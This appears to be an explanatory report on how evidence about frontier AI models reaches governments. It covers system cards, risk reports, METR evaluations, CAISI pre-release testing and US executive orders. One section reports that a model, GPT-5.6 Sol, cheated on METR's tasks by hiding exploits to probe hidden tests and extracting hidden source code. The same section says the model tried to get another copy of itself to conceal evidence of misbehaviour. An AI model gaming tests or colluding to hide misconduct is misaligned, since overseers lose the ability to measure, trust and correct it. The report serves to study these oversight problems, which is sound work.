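# What AI developers tell governments, and what governments must decide: how evidence about frontier models reaches the law

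## Why developers hold the evidence and governments hold the authority

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Few companies qualify, because one such model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten of them in the United States, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts roughly five. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models write software, help with scientific research and, when working as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The same abilities could help an attacker damage a power grid or make a biological weapon, and a developer could lose control of its own system.

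A government must learn about these dangers before it can regulate them, and the companies know far more about their models than any government does. But the companies cannot make rules that bind one another. Much of AI policy since 2023 has been an attempt to get the companies' knowledge to the governments that can make such rules.

Lawmakers have trouble even defining a frontier developer. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, uses the same figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is the wrong measure. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a small model called o1-mini that beat many frontier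 models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They would rather use a company's yearly spending on AI research, for example $1 billion, partly because a legislator without technical training can understand a company's budget more easily than the properties of its models.

### The information gap

The information gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its models and what a government knows. Most of the gap exists because the developer keeps the models on servers it controls, holds the training records, logs of customer use and unreleased versions, and employs most of the specialists who could interpret them.

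Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester with an ordinary account learns more about the refusals than about the abilities behind them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, gets fuller access through voluntary agreements with developers. They frequently give it copies with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a May 2026 press release from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had never used.

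A government can test the right copy of a model and still misjudge it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many current models do better when given more computing time per question, so a government laboratory with less hardware may see a weaker model than the developer's engineers see. Testing models separately could also miss what they might do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that works skilfully without supervision but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker one that has it. If a dangerous property does emerge, it will probably be during training, when the model is hardest to assess and outsiders are least likely to be present.

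A developer may also see misuse in its usage logs before any victim notices it. Anthropic's *Policy*, an undated page on the company's website, says that in late 2025 the company disrupted the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. The attackers had used Anthropic's model, Claude.

Governments also have difficulty staffing this work. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Collin Burns lost the post of CAISI director within days in April 2026, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relayed. A government that appoints former company staff to such posts will have to answer questions about their loyalties,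 but excluding them shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

ABC News describes how the US road-safety regulator crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The regulator can buy and crash a car without asking the manufacturer, but no government can buy the unreleased version of a frontier model on the open market.

Much is also still unknown, even to developers, and the law affects how hard they look. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a statute covering only models with dangerous properties would give companies a reason not to investigate those properties. They concede that the public's reliance on developers for information "may be disturbing", but they expect it to last for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and far more independent testing than today. They are probably right that developers will go on producing most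 of the raw evidence. But governments can spend money to rely less on developers' interpretation of it, as the British budget suggests.

### What only a state can do

A company can keep a promise to test its models, but it cannot make a competitor do the same. A company that holds back a risky model while its rivals release theirs loses customers, and the public may be no safer. A law that applies to all developers removes that disadvantage.

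Governments can also demand answers. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what to hand over, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Senator Ed Markey joked that they would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas.

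Governments can back their demands on developers with the power to punish. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages from developers that failed to take reasonable care against mass casualties or losses above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would go further and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is blocking power, the legal authority to stop, delay or reverse the release or use of a model.

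Finally, voters can remove a government whose AI policy they dislike, but not a company's board. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question covered AI and data centres together, and people have separate grievances about data centres, such as their electricity use. So the poll is better evidence that voters care than of what they want done about dangerous capabilities.

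Governments that have authority don't necessarily use it well. In a July 2026 interview, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the American approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). Two months later, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

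### How the companies describe the division of work

In January 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went to Washington to brief lawmakers. He told Axios that his company wanted to be "quite honest brokers, to generate information and pass it on". He said he was uneasy that Anthropic had so much more information about the technology than lawmakers did, and he wanted them to see how important it was for the government to develop and understand it for itself. Anthropic states on its policy page that only a government can make rules that bind the whole industry and carry "the force of law". In the simplest case, the developer finds out what its models can do and reports it, and the government decides what to require and enforces the decision.

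Other companies have said much the same. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. He asked Congress to replace this private system with mandatory national requirements, independent verification and democratically accountable standards.

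Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a somewhat different arrangement. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains that his model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices Wall Street with the industry's money and under a federal regulator's oversight. Developers would share models with a similar AI body up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first and, The Decoder reports, mandatory later. The industry-funded body would design the tests, with the state's backing. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institution, called the proposal "obviously self-serving" and likened the companies' position to that of a sovereign power, but said Hassabis was wise to acknowledge that the companies need governments' cooperation.

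Agreeing on something this general commits the companies to little, and each of them has preferences about the rules themselves. In the same 2024 interview, Clark asked for ample funding for government testing bodies, clear copyright rules for training data, and a legal right to know when one is talking to an AI system. He also warned against trying to design "perfect, intricate regulatory regimes" from scratch. Someone who wants particular policies can still report facts honestly, but lawmakers have to separate those facts from the policies he wants. If they stop doing so, they risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator or lawmaker serves the regulated industry instead of the public.

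### From a test result to an enforceable order

Suppose a developer suspects, before release, that a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used operating systems. This is realistic, since Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software in 2026. Turning the suspicion into a rule that the company must obey takes five steps: measuring, sharing, checking, legislating and enforcing.

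A developer uses capability evaluations to test what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. It can share the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to report the tests, risks and safeguards. It can also write a risk report, which argues how dangerous its models currently are and why the safeguards are sufficient. Or it can grant pre-release access, which lets a government body test the model before the public or business customers can use it. That body may check the developer's claims, as may an independent evaluator, an organisation outside both the developer and the government.

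Legislators then decide what to require. American states have so far favoured disclosure laws, which make developers publish or report information without setting how safe a model must be. These laws may require incident reports, which notify an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. Whichever authority can fine a company or stop a model enforces the law.

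The process that carries evidence into law can be strong at most stages and still leave the company free to do as it likes. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) centres on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. Yet, as the Institute for Security and Technology observes, CAISI could not block the model, and a deadline would let the developer go ahead if the evaluation was not finished in time. Governments can also take enforcement action before they pass legislation. In June 2026, when no federal statute on frontier models was in force, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* notes.

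### The public bodies and their legal status

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as "pivoting away from 'safety'". In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre has no power under this mandate to stop a release. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is awkward because its own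 test results might support such regulation. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte was still calling for a law to make the centre permanent. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like its American counterpart, it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers.

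The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them under the EU's AI Act.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's disclosure law, in September 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Under the law, the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports, and the state's attorney general handles cases against developers.

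### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

American federal policy on frontier models began with company promises. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at the start of December 2026 Congress had still not turned these promises into a comprehensive law, while states were passing their own legislation. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) mentions the 2023 executive order.

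| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the Biden administration | ABC News |
| October 2023 | Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The National |
| 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute's industry consortium starts work | FedScoop |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
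| 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | FedScoop |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Fortune |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes a framework for a national AI law | Broadband Breakfast |
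| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| By 3 June 2026 | The White House issues Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department imposes temporary export restrictions affecting Anthropic | Financial Express |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
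| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules | Lehane |
| September 2026 | Trump and leading AI companies agree a voluntary safety pact | ABC News |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan outlines a new FRONTIER Act that would spare stricter state laws | Broadband Breakfast |

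## What developers measure and publish about their own models

Most of what a government knows about a frontier model comes from tests that the developer chose, built and ran. Officials usually see the result as a short conclusion in a system card, for example that a model "meets our Critical threshold". Such a conclusion combines measurement with the company's judgement. Officials need to tell the two apart, because another laboratory can repeat the measurement, but officials can only agree or disagree with the judgement.

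Two good examples are Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026.

### From a danger to a conclusion

The developer first chooses which dangers to test for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment", which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend when a lot is at stake. OpenAI has its own list in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This judgement matters because a card contains no results for a danger that nobody tested.

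Next, engineers build a test, because they can't let a model attack a real power grid. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on a cyber test called ExploitBench and 42.4% on another called ExploitGym. The perfect score means that ExploitBench has become too easy to show the limits of Astra's abilities.

A model's test score depends on which tools the developer gives it, how long it may work and which safeguards are on. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic corrected a passage that had given a limit of one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The budget had been unlimited, which is a large difference for an outsider trying to repeat the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, for general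 use, has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. An official reading a biology score needs to know which configuration produced it.

Then the developer compares the results with a threshold that it wrote itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a suitably equipped model at the Critical cyber level can work out on its own how to attack "many well-protected systems" through previously unknown flaws. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "well-protected". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It cited several days of internal evaluations "in addition to expert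 assessments". By 3 September, OpenAI was saying that Astra met the threshold. Experts who had seen the same scores could reasonably have reached that conclusion earlier or later than OpenAI did.

The company also decides what to do when a model crosses the threshold. A model rated "Critical" can still be released. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, after saying that only a group of testers would initially get its advanced cyber capabilities. That may well have been the right decision, but test results alone could not have determined it.

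Finally, the developer publishes a conclusion, which for Opus 5 rests on a comparison with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose "very low alignment risk", and that it shows no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic used similar reasoning for Opus 4.8. Comparing models this way saves a lot of work and is often sensible. But if the company misjudged Fable 5, it has probably misjudged Opus 5 as well, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous task.

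Developers can also change their thresholds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to a change in how Anthropic describes the danger of novel biological and chemical weapons. The test used to be whether a model could significantly help people trying to make them, and is now whether it could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz considers the new test strictly harder to meet, and he doubts that a lack of such specialists is the only obstacle that matters. He also points out that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. A narrower definition may be easier to test against, which would be a good reason to adopt it. But if a legislator wrote "the developer's own thresholds" into a statute, the company could change what the law requires by revising those thresholds.

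A model's card can also change after release. According to the Astra card's change log, OpenAI (2026) added a note on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. An official who downloaded the card on launch day would have only the older results.

### One model and three time horizons

Sometimes the measurement itself depends on judgement. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same data.

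METR was estimating Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in far less time. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, so a few long tasks can greatly affect a strong model's estimate.

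Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software, and METR had to decide how to score those attempts.

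| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the first figure, about a day and a half of human work, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A policymaker who saw only that figure would probably conclude that Sol adds little to what other companies' models can do, and that there is no hurry to make a new rule.

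An estimate of 71 hours would mean that Sol could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly two working weeks. This would look like a sudden jump, because METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, and an official might want more testing before the model spread further. If the estimate were more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, the same official might think that Sol could carry out whole research projects or cyberattacks alone, and might start looking for emergency powers.

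METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The highest counts answers that Sol obtained by breaking the test as successes, and it lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three figures.

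METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion, the finding most useful to a regulator, on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

A non-disclosure agreement also required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says that both informally understood the review to be a check for confidential material, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

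For a government, the cheating may matter more than the time horizon. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This reassured METR somewhat, because if OpenAI can detect such incidents and is willing to report them, it would probably also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. According to METR, tests before release can't establish whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better, since that takes deep access to the company's internal systems. A system card that reports few problems is therefore hard to interpret, particularly when the previous model's card reported many.

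### Risk reports

A system card covers a model at its launch. Anthropic also publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that since the policy was rewritten in 2026, the company has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic therefore has to report on risk regularly, whether or not it is launching a new product.

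It makes sense for a risk report to be an argument, because test scores alone can't show that the risk is low. That conclusion also depends on premises about who might attack, what else they would need and how well the safeguards work. If the company writes these premises down, a critic can identify a weak one, as Mowshowitz did with the assumption about scarce specialists.

The rules on outside review have developed quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has separate sections on redactions, the selection of reviewers and the access they get. This is more than most companies offer, but Anthropic still writes the report, proposes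 the reviewers and can rewrite the policy.

The same policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. GovAI quotes Anthropic's statement that these are "no hard commitments", though the company accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility. The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause, and he complains that it broke promises on which many people had relied. Flexibility has some merit when nobody knows what next year's models will do, but it also means that a government can use a risk report as evidence of Anthropic's current beliefs, and much less as a guarantee of how the company will act.

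### Evidence about jobs and about AI research

Developers also have evidence about how people use AI at work, because the conversations pass through their servers. Anthropic launched its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, in February 2025. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Jack Clark described the index as a way to give society data it needs about AI's effects on the world. The first edition classed 57% of use as augmentation, in which a person works with Claude, and 43% as automation, in which Claude does the task directly. Clark admitted that the distinction was subtle.

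For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) studied conversations on its consumer site and traffic from businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. It also estimated how often Claude succeeds and found that the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic used this rate to refine its estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI. It weighted each task by Claude's success at it and by its importance to the job, rather than only counting the share of an occupation's tasks that people bring to Claude. By this measure, Claude was proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

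No outside economist could have assembled these data, and they are useful to labour ministries. But they describe Claude's customers, who are an unusual group. In the first edition, 37.2% of queries concerned computing and mathematics, mainly software engineering, and Axios suggested this might reflect Claude's popularity with programmers. Usage data also cannot show whether an employer hired fewer people as a result. To find that out, a government needs the payroll and employment records it already holds.

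Outsiders know even less about how much AI is speeding up its own development. In a June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show this and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. The essay's best-known figure was that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. It is easy to read too much into that figure, because code is only part of research, and writing it faster doesn't speed up the rest by the same amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck inside the company.

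In September 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If that is right, it is among the most important numbers any developer has given governments, because a company whose models do much of its research might improve them faster than a legislature can respond. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude might overstate or understate its role, and "leading" a piece of research is less clearly defined than writing a line of code. Rating error alone probably can't explain so large a rise, but I would still not want a law to depend on the 26% figure until outside researchers had rated a sample of the same work by hand.

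A company also decides which of its findings to publish, and OpenAI's economists have reportedly quarrelled over this. Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, relaying reporting by WIRED, says his internal farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other researcher left too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes an allegation that the company has become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace.

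According to a summary of WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. The summary also reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. The allegation of advocacy comes largely from unnamed sources and one employee's farewell message, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI buried any particular result. But hiring more economists doesn't settle who decides what they may publish. An official who reads a company's economic research should ask what the team studied but didn't release.

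### How complete the reporting is

Two studies have tried to score what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, and their replies raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

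The average final score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter, kept only nine unchanged and added companies that scored badly. The drop in participation is better evidence that transparency declined. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic was among those that submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled its report themselves.

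A government worried about dangerous capabilities will find the details more useful than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score might partly reflect answers the model saw in training. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone to sue.

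Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the promises that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group.

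| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency about risks (Wan and colleagues) | Transparency about safeguards in the model (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 60% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 40% | 60% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 20% | 0% |
| IBM | 53.3% | 100% | 80% |

Google does well in one study and poorly in the other, while IBM does better in the study where Google does poorly. The studies cover different periods and ask different questions, so a company could truthfully cite whichever rates it higher. Both also predate the 2026 system cards. Wan and colleagues scored Anthropic on Claude 4 and OpenAI on o3, which the companies have since replaced several times.

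The White House study also shows how hard it is to check a vague promise such as "advancing privacy". The two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of the ratings, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise without publishing evidence, since only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly.

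This caveat matters most for security. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, though some of them may have guarded their weights well and preferred not to explain how. The study gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be the right one, because with eleven companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.

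The companies also committed to sharing information with governments. All of them belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

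## Letting governments test models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic signed those agreements in August 2024, and the Trump administration kept them. It renegotiated the terms to fit its own priorities, MeriTalk reports, and in May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials can therefore run their own tests on a model before its release rather than rely on the developer's scores alone. But they can test only what the company agrees to show them, and the public may never find out what they learned.

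### What a government tester does

The developer gives CAISI access to the model, often a copy with weakened safeguards. The agreements also provide for sharing information. The developer's own test results are an obvious thing to share, because testers can use them to decide where to look first.

CAISI's staff then evaluate abilities relevant to national security. According to NIST, specialists from other agencies may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which is probably the best reason to involve a government. Judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work may require classified information that few company employees can lawfully see.

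The developer and officials elsewhere in government can then learn the results. If the results are bad, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and CAISI can't require the developer to make any. An alarmed tester would have to persuade the company or find another department with the power to act.

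### The reporting system that researchers proposed in 2024

The US government once had firmer plans under President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to tell it about their most powerful models, including who held the weights and what safety testers had found. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what a full reporting system might look like. Noam Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his nine co-authors were also based, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry.

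They sorted the information by who should receive it:

| Category | What the developer would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, training methods, present and expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers, independent experts |
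| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, cases where the company's procedures failed | Government, other developers, independent experts |

A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues hoped that this rule would encourage companies to take part and stop the rest from free-riding. Commercial secrets would go only to governments, though the researchers admit that these are hard to separate from safety information. For example, a new way of aligning a model with its developer's intentions may make the model both safer and more capable, and it isn't clear whether rivals should see it.

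The independent experts would also advise governments on what to ask for. The government body would need enough security to protect the information, enough technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Kolt and colleagues named the US AI Safety Institute as one suitable recipient. They warned that governments would need significant time and talent to build up this combination of qualities.

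The US arrangement has one advantage over the reporting system Kolt and colleagues proposed, because a tester with access to the model can find something the developer missed, while a report contains only what the developer chose to write down. In most other respects, the US arrangement is narrower. Testing before release comes after most of the training, and it can't reveal a near miss inside the company unless the company mentions it. Kolt and colleagues also wanted to reward companies for taking part by giving them access to competitors' safety findings, but developers don't gain that access by letting CAISI test their models. Without that reward, their reasons to cooperate are goodwill, useful feedback and the wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

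The legal duty also ended when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. For the next sixteen months, federal testing relied only on agreements.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration changed its mind because of Claude Mythos Preview and the thousands of software flaws it had found. Officials first considered a stricter order than the one Trump eventually signed. An early, unsigned draft would have made vetting before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and the May draft would have given the government 90 days of access. The companies wanted 14 days, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

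Trump had planned to sign the executive order on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a voluntary version with a 30-day limit.

The Federal Register printed the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section sets up this procedure:

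1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of benchmarks for models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
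3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government may choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer could comply by giving officials only a few days. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, so officials could have more than a month to raise concerns before public release. But the procedure does not oblige the developer to wait if the tests are unfinished or the results are bad.

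The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the designation. CAISI's agreements with developers cover national security risks more generally.

Strangely, the order doesn't mention CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of the officials the lead agencies must consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. That would be sensible, but it depends on how the agencies choose to work.

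Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the third section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the government cannot use that section to create a licence. But the order's general provisions preserve whatever authority other laws already give to federal agencies. Despite the order's use of the word "voluntary", the Commerce Department could therefore restrict exports of Anthropic's models in the same month without contradicting it.

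Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also praised it. The companies had good reason to, because the review period had just been cut by two-thirds. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

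### A framework that the public can't read

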